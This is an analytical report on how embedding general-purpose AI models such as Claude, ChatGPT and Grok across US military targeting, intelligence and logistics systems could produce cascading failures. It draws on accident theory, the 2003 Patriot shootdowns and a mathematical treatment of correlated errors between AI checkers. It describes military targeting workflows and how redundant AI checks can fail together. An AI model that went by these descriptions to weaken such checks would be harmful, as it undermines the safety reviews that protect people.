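# Cascading risks from general-purpose AI spread across military systems

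## Where general-purpose AI is used in armed forces

A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that people can use for many tasks. The most familiar are large language models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which developers train on very large collections of text and computer code. Each can summarise a report, answer questions about a set of records, write software or draft a plan. Claude was the first such model to reach the US military's classified networks, under a partnership that Anthropic and the data company Palantir announced in November 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. US forces now use models from several companies, and other countries are buying or testing similar tools.

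Armed forces can embed a general-purpose AI model in functions such as intelligence analysis, targeting, logistics and cyber defence by building it into the tools and routines used for that work. Functions that used to run on separate software can now depend on the same model, so a fault in that model could affect several of them.

### General-purpose and single-task AI

Military AI is much older than chatbots. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) mentions an American program from the late 1980s that optimised the transport of personnel and supplies. Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, also began with a narrow purpose. Its computer-vision models, which find and label objects in images, sorted drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Engineers train such systems on examples of one task. A system may count vehicles in a satellite photograph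 very well, but it cannot summarise an intercepted message.

General-purpose models grew out of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. They learn broad patterns in their training data, and users adapt them to particular jobs. Mishra and colleagues point out that this lowers the cost of entry for smaller states, which can license a model instead of building one.

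Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that narrow systems do one task and stay fixed, while generative models do many tasks and change constantly. A tester can run a vehicle detector on a few thousand labelled photographs and report an error rate, but no single error rate describes a model that one office uses for travel forms and another for ranking targets.

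### How one model reaches many functions

On its own, a language model only turns inputs into outputs, so armed forces use it through other software. The most important example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for Project Maven and which officials and journalists usually call "Maven". CSIS describes it as a single map-based interface for intelligence and targeting. In 2024, it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

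Maven uses language models through a layer that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Staff can use several tools on this layer to analyse documents they upload, set up assistants with access to an organisation's own information, or build new functions without writing code. All of these tools can run on one underlying model. Non-specialists can use this complicated system because, as Al-Monitor (2026) notes, they can question it in ordinary language.

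Data links extend the reach of general-purpose AI further by turning one system's output into another's input. CSIS recounts a Palantir example from March 2026 in which an outside AI system detected objects, Maven took in the detections, and language-model assistants answered questions about them.

Software agents add a third route. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out several steps by itself, such as running a scheduled search and sending someone the results. In June 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced a set of agents in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. They are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options within seconds. According to the release, they do not select or strike targets autonomously. The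 release contains no test results. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

Staff also build many agents themselves. A defence intelligence official interviewed for Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* was enthusiastic about this, but said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

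### One operation, from sensor to damage assessment

The functions connect in an air campaign. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), which draws on reporting by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes the staff work behind a strike. Other accounts describe which parts of that work now use software.

The process starts with data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. Maven then puts these detections on the same map as the other data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling the data.

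An intelligence directorate uses this material to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Maven cross-references its sources to propose targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that after Palantir added Claude, commanders could also ask for lists of targets by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance.

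A specialist called a weaponeer then matches each target with a munition. Maven's recommendation algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other strike assets by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. A lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision. Planners convert the target database into a war plan, and the operations staff breaks the plan into air tasking orders for up to two days ahead. Maven can generate courses of action for units to follow. Drafting whole battle plans with AI is still at the research stage. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, a testbed that soldiers and scientists use to try it out.

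Supply is the least connected part. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September 2026 that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Later that month, he told a conference that the department was "not good at" integrating its supply chains with the rest of its data (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Both statements can be true if Maven displays logistics information but does not yet link a strike plan to the factory that must replace the missiles. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied how AI could speed up ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties, but these uses are possibilities it explored, not systems already in service.

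After the strike, sensors collect evidence of the damage. Klare reports that Maven with Claude could review damage assessments and produce new target lists within minutes, so the assessment that ends one operation supplies the targets that begin the next.

More of this work now happens in one system. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a detected target, compares strike options, orders the attack and watches the result without switching systems. Stanley has said the same work once took eight or nine systems, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes a similar count of "six, eight, ten". The work also takes fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

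### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

Senior officials have spoken on the record about Maven's part in Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. CSIS credits the platform with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Claude's role in the US campaign in Iran is harder to establish. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, presents it as central. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) lists its uses as planning, targeting support and battlefield simulation, but says only that staff "likely" accessed it through Palantir's platforms.

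Sources disagree about how much Claude mattered to Maven. Forecast International describes it as a late addition that coordinated other modules. It says that separate models detected the objects, that the software for merging data and assessing damage was older than any language model, and that Maven could have run without Claude, though with more manual steps. It also calls its picture of Maven's internal structure somewhat speculative. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives language models far more credit, saying they increased targeting speed fivefold on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the figure but gives no measurement to support it.

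These accounts are compatible, because a layer that coordinates other modules is involved in most of a workflow even if it is recent and replaceable. Claude's position between the modules and the users matters more for assessing shared faults than whether it ever proposed a target.

The Pentagon has since replaced Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on use led to a blacklisting. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That month, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that all Maven work had moved to other models months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). BBC reporting in Prensa Libre also indicates that the department has stopped using Claude (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas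 de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). In Michael's opinion, Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He also called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. By then the department had raised the number of AI vendors it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

Maven has kept growing. Palantir claims that the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years, which roughly fits the official numbers. Starting from the 20,000 users reported for May 2025, that rate would give about 50,000 in January 2026 and 127,000 in September. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, gave Harper's conference audience figures of about 50,000 and over 100,000. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October.

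### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a web portal that gives US defence staff access to commercial language models. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the first model available, and ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The portal is cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and ChatGPT is intended for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how officials have also encouraged staff to use AI to write reports to Congress.

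Published figures for the use of GenAI.mil differ. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that Mazol said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and that about half a million, or one in six, seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. A Google Public Sector advertisement, *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, calls the same 1.7 million "daily users", which is more than three times the official estimate of daily use. The highest official figure, over 2 million users in a single week, appears in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). It is hard to reconcile with the total of 1.7 million given days earlier, unless the two officials counted different things.

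Officials have also given conflicting accounts of agents. Early in 2026, a senior official said that staff had built 100,000 of them on GenAI.mil. In September, another official told Vincent that building agents there was impossible, and that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. Access may differ between offices, or the 100,000 may include simple saved instructions.

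The Pentagon plans to deploy frontier models (the most capable on the market) more widely on its secret and top-secret networks. It had already signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Documents obtained by Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence. These contracts are better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of what troops now use.

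### Israel, Ukraine, China and the NATO states

There is less public evidence from other countries, and much of it concerns older kinds of AI. The clearest case is Israel, whose Lavender and Gospel systems process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to support targeting. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists both among systems that classify people or objects, and reports that Israel has used four digital tools in Gaza that rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Only some of the four use AI. Mishra and colleagues discuss Lavender and Gospel as part of the wave that general-purpose models set off, but give no evidence that either runs on such a model.

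Ukraine has used Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine commercial satellite imagery with classified intelligence, notably in the liberation of Kherson. Both Ukraine and Russia field drones and munitions that use AI to recognise targets, but this is a single task rather than a general-purpose use.

For China, Mishra and colleagues cite one documented use of a general-purpose model, in which researchers at Xi'an Technological University used DeepSeek's model to generate military simulations. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state security organs on request, so the armed forces could easily gain access to commercial models. But the simulation work was university research, and it doesn't show how far the People's Liberation Army has adopted them.

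NATO's communications agency acquired Maven in March 2025, and CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users. Neither CSIS nor Forecast International identifies the language model, if any, in the alliance's version. Britain tested ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026), and *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the price at $300 million. The purchase does not show that Polish forces are using the system yet.

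### Functions that remain outside

Some military functions still run without general-purpose models, even in the United States. In Maven, dedicated computer-vision models detect objects, and a human commander formally approves each strike. Maven is therefore a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally decides.

Governments have reserved nuclear launch for people more explicitly than any other function. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control such decisions. Palantir's list of Maven's basic capabilities, which CSIS reproduces, does not mention nuclear command. These facts do not rule out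 the use of language models in the surrounding work. Palantir's list is not exhaustive, and a promise that a human will decide does not specify which software may summarise the warning reports that person reads.

### Hallucination and unfamiliar inputs

Two weaknesses of these models matter in almost every function. The first is hallucination, the production of false statements in fluent and specific language. A language model generates its answer piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the text so far. The likely continuation is usually true on subjects that the training data covers well. Where coverage is thin, an invented unit name or grid reference can be as probable as the real one, and the sentence containing it reads just as smoothly.

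Hallucination rates vary widely by task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions and, when asked about things that do not exist, invented answers up to 94 percent of the time. Developers have since replaced those models, and the percentages are not error rates for Maven. Maven also supplies documents for a model to work from, which should reduce hallucination. The officials quoted by Harper and Vincent give counts of users and targets but not of errors.

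Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a transformer performs only a limited amount of computation for each token, or fragment of text, and must therefore hallucinate when a task requires more. The limit per token is real, but a model can write out many intermediate steps or hand a calculation to other software, so the argument applies less to today's agents than to a model answering in one go.

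The other weakness appears when inputs differ from the training data. A detector trained on vehicles in desert light may miss the same vehicles under snow or netting, or may return a confident wrong label without warning. Human Rights Watch therefore cautions that data from one conflict may be a poor basis for testing a system meant for another. Broad training gives general-purpose models some protection, since fewer subjects are entirely new to them, but classified material remains a gap. Mazol told Harper's audience that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data, and that secure computing power is scarce.

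Some developers have responded by moving back towards specialised systems. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes WarClaw, an agent tool that former military operators trained on actual military tasks, as part of a trend towards smaller, custom models. Stanley also wants models sized for each job, mainly to save computing power. But the Pentagon's largest deployments still run on the big commercial models.

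## What counts as a cascading failure

When a language model generates a false grid reference, the error may affect only one draft report, which an analyst corrects. Or it may appear in a target list, a supply plan and a briefing, either because one model produced all three or because each office copied it from the previous one. The repair depends on which of these happened.

### Isolated, common-cause, propagated and interaction failures

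An isolated failure harms only one system. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a Texas National Security Review study of military software accidents, mentions drones that crashed because the buttons for different settings looked too much alike. One crash does not make the next drone more likely to crash, so a commander can send a spare while engineers fix the controls.

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a component, a data source or a weakness. An identical backup is little help because it has the same weakness. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the battery's software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Only one battery failed that night, but any other running the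 same software for as long would have had the same weakness. Specialists had already written a patch but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computers for so long without a restart. The remedy is to correct the shared part everywhere or to build the backup from different parts.

Propagation occurs when one system's wrong output becomes another system's input and someone acts on it. In 1979, data from a training tape entered the American missile-warning computers, which reported a major Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States took the first steps towards retaliation. More reliable receiving equipment would not have helped, because it would have received the same false report. The remedy is a check between the systems, such as a label that makes live computers reject test data or a rule that staff confirm an alarm with a separate sensor.

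An interaction failure is harm caused by how systems affect each other, even though each works as designed. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. In one reconstruction, the ship's Aegis combat system changed the airliner's track number (the label for an object on radar) to match the one another American ship had entered. Aegis then reused the old number for a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they may have heard about the Navy aircraft, which was descending, instead of the airliner. If so, both ships' computers followed their rules, and the remedy was to change the rules or at least to alert the crew when a number changed.

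*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applies the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to friendly fire. Leveson argues that a reliable system can still be unsafe, and that risk calculations are misleading when they treat the events that start an accident as independent.

### Cascades, large accidents and "systemic risk"

A cascading failure spreads beyond the function where it began, by common cause, propagation or interaction. With a common cause, a fault that staff first notice in one function is already present in the others, and nothing travels between the systems.

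An accident counts as a cascade if the failure crosses from one military function to another, regardless of how many people die. The Vincennes disaster killed many people, but it was not a cascade because the failure stayed within air defence. A cascade can also do little harm. If an assistant's wrong fuel figure passes from a logistics summary into a flight plan, and a commander cancels one sortie as a result, the failure has crossed between functions. Analysts may classify the same accident differently, depending partly on how finely they divide military work into functions.

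"Systemic risk" has another meaning in AI policy. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the European Union's AI Act, which uses the phrase for risks from the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affect the EU market or could harm public health, safety, rights or society as a whole. Under the Act's definition, these risks can spread "at scale across the value chain", the series of firms that build, adapt and sell a model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*).

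The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk is mainly a test of scale. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 academic documents and sorted systemic risks into 13 categories, including discrimination, environmental damage and the erosion of democracy. They found that these harms usually accumulate instead of arriving suddenly. Many involve no cascade, and a cascade inside one headquarters would fall far below the Act's threshold. Systemic risk and cascading failure overlap in the Act's Recital 110, which mentions events that start a "chain reaction" affecting a whole city or field of activity. The financial meaning of systemic risk, the collapse of a whole financial system through interconnected failures, is closer to a cascade.

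### Perrow's normal accidents

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of why complicated technologies fail. He concentrated on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that its operators did not expect and cannot understand at the time. It has tight coupling if steps follow each other so quickly or rigidly that there is little time or slack to stop an error. An air-defence crew with a minute to decide is tightly coupled, while a depot with two weeks of fuel is loosely coupled because a late delivery leaves time to find another supplier.

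Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that its operators could not have foreseen. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, although they may be rare. The 1979 alert fits his description well, because it involved a combination of events that no sensible test plan would have included. The training data entered the system at the same time as a brief circuit failure at a ground station. The last live messages also happened to carry the block number 001, and the training data began at 002, so the false data looked like a continuation of the real sequence.

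Engineers cannot eliminate cascading failures just by adding safeguards, because safeguards are also parts and can interact with the rest of the system. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) gives the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and added to the operators' confusion.

Perrow also saw a conflict in how people must run these systems. Tight coupling favours central control, so that everyone carries out a prepared response at once, while complexity favours local control, so that the people who know the equipment can improvise. Decentralising loosens the coupling but makes the organisation more complex, and centralising has the opposite effect. Perrow concluded that no organisation could fully satisfy both demands.

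However, his theory does not give an accident rate. Williams and Yampolskiy cite an objection by Shrivastava and colleagues that an inevitable accident does not matter in practice if it is likely to happen long after the system is retired.

### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers studied organisations that, by Perrow's account, should have had frequent disasters but did not. The US Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, for example, have excellent safety records despite their complex, interdependent equipment. Williams and Yampolskiy list the traits that the organisational theorist Karl Weick found in such organisations. Their leaders put safety first, they keep redundant equipment, they train constantly, often in simulators, and their staff watch for small signs of trouble. They deal with Perrow's conflict between central and local control by centralising goals and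 culture while leaving decisions to the people on the spot.

This is strong evidence that organisation matters, but much of it comes from favourable conditions. In battle, safety has to compete with other aims, but it did not in many of the military operations these researchers studied, such as non-combat flying. Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot system, adds in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that several of the most reliable organisations had to create subcultures that put them at odds with the services around them.

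Units can also slowly replace written procedures with easier local ones, which work until an emergency requires everyone to act together again. Scott Snook, who studied the accidental shootdown of two American helicopters over Iraq, called this "practical drift." Shrivastava and colleagues used the idea to reconcile the two schools. They argued that high-reliability practices prevent accidents as long as people keep them up, and that Perrow's conflict returns once the practices lapse.

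### Accidents that begin in software development

Ding thinks both schools begin their analysis too late, with the armed force that operates a system. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions were made in the concept stage. The US military has usually bought software through a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the product, and its users try it only near the end. Ding argues that this process produces confusing controls, leaves hazards undiscovered because developers do not know how crews will behave, and makes known faults too expensive to repair. The Dhahran patch illustrates the gap between developers and crews.

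On the Vincennes, Aegis correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so controllers had to compare readings and work out the trend in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on Navy ships in the Vietnam War, had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the mid-1970s and lost. His managers had some good reasons: the screen was crowded, more data might overload the crew, and the radar's beam could make the calculation unreliable. But Jaffe recalls that the Navy discussed the software specification with RCA in one meeting of a few hours. The missing indicator may have caused the error, but the track-number mix-up could also explain it.

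The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. Its commanding officer had put the navigation system into backup mode, which let several stations take over the steering, and the crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The system used touch screens instead of physical throttles, and its developers had not consulted the Navy's human-factors specialists. The crew were also exhausted and poorly trained, as high-reliability theorists would have predicted. But the commander had grown used to backup mode partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. High-reliability theorists generally approve of experienced operators who work around a procedure, but this workaround removed built-in safeguards.

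Ding's last case is a success from the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force scheduled flights with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its in-house software unit. Kessel Run develops programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. The tool began to fail under the load of an operation that reached 2,627 flights. Developers and liaison officers worked out fixes with the users and installed them within 12 hours. Ding accepts that one mission is a short trial, and that rapid updates may not suit nuclear command and control.

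The cases show that decisions made years earlier contributed to the accidents. They are weaker evidence that waterfall development raises the accident rate, because Ding selected three well-known accidents and one success, all American, and did not compare them with waterfall-built systems that ran safely. He is more convincing about blame, since the official report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentions RCA.

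His remedy also carries a risk for general-purpose AI, because an update that reaches every user within hours can spread a new fault as quickly as it can repair a shared one.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, injuring nobody. The Patriot's software was much simpler than a language model, but several separate organisations and machines contributed to each shootdown, so the case is a useful test of the classification.

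The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March, or early on 23 March local time. As it began to descend, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure of the aircraft's transponder, the device that should have answered the query.

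The British inquiry report, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), gives eight groups of contributory factors. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the descending jet matched them. Planners had laid out the return route without considering the Patriots' positions. The Patriot crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado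 as its path changed if the crew had waited.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which two Patriot missiles destroyed near Karbala on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery mistakenly reported an Iraqi missile to its command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real, and the centre ordered the launch.

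Hawley gives a different account of that order. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put launchers on standby so that they could check again before firing. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's version, a precaution taken after the first accident contributed to the second.

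Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the MIT physicist Theodore Postol suggested that the interference may have come from batteries close together, which picked up each other's radar signals and calculated the position of a missile that did not exist. The defence analyst John Pike said in the same article that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. Postol was not part of the investigation, so his explanation is a hypothesis, though it agrees with Hawley's.

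| Cause | Aircraft | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder fault with no cockpit warning | Tornado | Isolated at first, then propagation when the battery treated silence as a sign of an enemy |
| Overly broad missile criteria | Tornado | Common cause for any battery using them |
| Communications equipment still in transit | Tornado | Propagation from supply into air defence |
| Return route that ignored Patriot positions | Tornado | Interaction |
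| Training to trust the system | Both | Common cause |
| Interference between radars (probable) | F/A-18 | Interaction |
| Batteries and command centre confirming each other's error | F/A-18 | Common cause, then propagation |
| "Ready" order while in automatic mode (Hawley's account) | F/A-18 | Interaction |

The Tornado's loss counts as a cascade because faults in aircraft equipment, supply and route planning all spread to air defence. In the F/A-18 case, the error passed between several units but stayed largely within air defence.

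Ding's theory fits the Tornado case best. The main causes were known beforehand. Operational testing had shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or added it to the training. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of independent advisers to the Pentagon, noted that the encrypted identification system had also performed badly in many exercises. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles for which a high tolerance of risk made sense, but the Patriot had to work in much more crowded skies.

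The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's normal accident theory better, because radar interference, two matching reports and an order with an unintended meaning combined within moments. Ding himself regards it as the shootdown most compatible with the theory. But false targets were not new. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a paper on the 1991 war, has a section on false targets that Patriots detected then, though these did not necessarily have the same cause.

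High-reliability theory explains why nobody stopped either sequence. After 1991 the Army had reduced Patriot crews' experience and training. Better-trained, more experienced crews might have questioned the F/A-18 track, but they could have done less for the Tornado because they had only one minute to act and no identification signal.

Hawley combines all three theories. He calls the shootdowns normal accidents, says Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations, and blames waterfall development. He had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley thinks researchers can predict the kinds of error a system will produce but not when they will occur. That seems right, and it weakens Perrow's claim that such accidents are unavoidable, because the Army could have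 acted on a warning about the kind of error without knowing when it would occur.

An error rate that looks negligible in testing can cause deaths when a system makes millions of judgements and real threats are rare. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights past some 60 Patriot units, which engaged only nine enemy missiles. If every flight had passed every unit, there would have been 2.46 million chances for a mistake, and the two mistaken shootdowns would be an error rate of less than one in a million. Yet by Hawley's count, they were two of the Patriots' 11 engagements.

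After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the Patriot batteries from firing without its permission. That prevented further mistakes but effectively removed the Patriots from the war. Luckily, no more Iraqi missiles came. About two decades later, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet that its own side had misidentified as an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the carrier group first realised something was seriously wrong when its lawyer noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile's track.

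### Why risk might grow faster than the number of functions

The worry about embedding general-purpose AI across a military can be put as an argument:

1. Functions that use the same model share its faults, which adds common causes.
2. Data links and software agents connect functions, which adds paths for errors.
3. Software shortens the time between steps, which removes slack.
4. Therefore, embedding AI in more functions raises risk faster than the number of functions grows.

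Suppose that each of five military functions has a 1 percent chance of a serious software fault in a given month. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five occur in the same month is one in ten billion. If a single shared model causes them all, it is 1 percent. The average is 0.05 faults a month in both cases, so sharing a model makes faults coincide without making them more numerous. This raises risk disproportionately only if losing five functions at once is worse than losing them at different times. In war it usually would be, because staff use one function to check or replace another. A deliberate attack on a shared model or its data could also cause simultaneous faults. Models from different companies could fail together too if they make the same mistakes, in which case the Pentagon's move from one vendor to eight on its most secret networks will help less.

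The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of functions, since five functions form ten pairs and ten form 45. But few functions exchange data with every other, and if all of them connect through one platform such as Maven, each new function adds only one link. Links also carry corrections. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and the British inquiry thought a wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado. In the F/A-18 case, the links spread the mistake instead, because the second report was not an independent check. The most relevant evidence on which effect is stronger comes from studies of errors passing between AI agents and data systems.

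The people who fired on the Tornado had very little slack because they had to act so quickly. Maven's users may have more. The first day of the Iran campaign had over 1,000 targets, an average of about one every 86 seconds, but teams can review targets in parallel. Software that assembles data in minutes could even leave people more time to check it, if commanders used the time saved for checking. The school strike in Minab, Iran, is a test of what human review achieves in practice. War games and models of machine-speed escalation are relevant to what happens when both sides move quickly.

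The conclusion also depends on how reliable the shared model is. If it reduced the monthly fault rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the average number of faults would fall tenfold, but the chance of losing all five functions together would still rise from one in ten billion to one in a thousand. Whether a military should accept this tradeoff depends on how well it can fight without the model and how quickly it can notice a fault and switch the model off.

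## Failures that strike several systems at once

Military functions that use the same model share its faults, but separate models can also fail together. Models from different companies were trained on much of the same text, so they may misread the same report in the same way. When one system is used to catch another's mistakes, its usefulness depends heavily on how often both fail on the same case.

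### The mathematics of joint failure

Suppose two checkers examine a list of proposed targets, and each gets 5 percent of the cases wrong. If their errors are independent, the second checker would catch 95 percent of the first one's mistakes, and both would be wrong about the same case an average of once in 400 cases (5 percent times 5 percent).

Checkers are unlikely to fail independently because some cases are harder than others. For example, almost all checkers can recognise a tank on open sand but will struggle with one under netting. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows how this affects the chance of joint failure. The paper, written for NASA, analyses N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the finished versions vote on each answer.

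Their model gives every input x a difficulty θ(x), the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. If an engineer picks two programs at random, both fail on input x with probability θ(x) squared. Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the joint failure rate expected if the programs failed independently. A variance cannot be negative, so under these assumptions the joint failure rate is never lower than the squared mean, and the two are equal only if every input is equally hard. The programs still fail together when the teams work entirely separately, as Eckhardt and Lee assume, so the programmers need not have talked to each other or read the same textbook.

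The effect can be large. Say 90 percent of cases are easy, with an error rate of 1 percent, and the other 10 percent are hard, with an error rate of 41 percent. Each checker is still wrong 5 percent of the time on average:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%

But the chance that both are wrong is now:

0.9 × (1%)² + 0.1 × (41%)² = 1.69%

The two checkers fail together almost seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The second checker catches only about two-thirds of the first one's mistakes, and more than 99 percent of the joint failures occur on hard cases. A test set of mostly easy cases would hardly show the problem.

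Adding more checkers does not always help. If more than half of all possible checkers would get a case wrong, a majority vote among many of them is more likely to be wrong than a single checker.

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from one population, so the same inputs are hard for both. If different cases are hard for the two checkers, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose a camera has the 41 percent error rate on one tenth of cases, a radar has it on a different tenth, and both have a 1 percent error rate on everything else. They would fail together on 0.09 percent of cases, less than the 0.25 percent expected if their errors were independent.

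### Programs written separately

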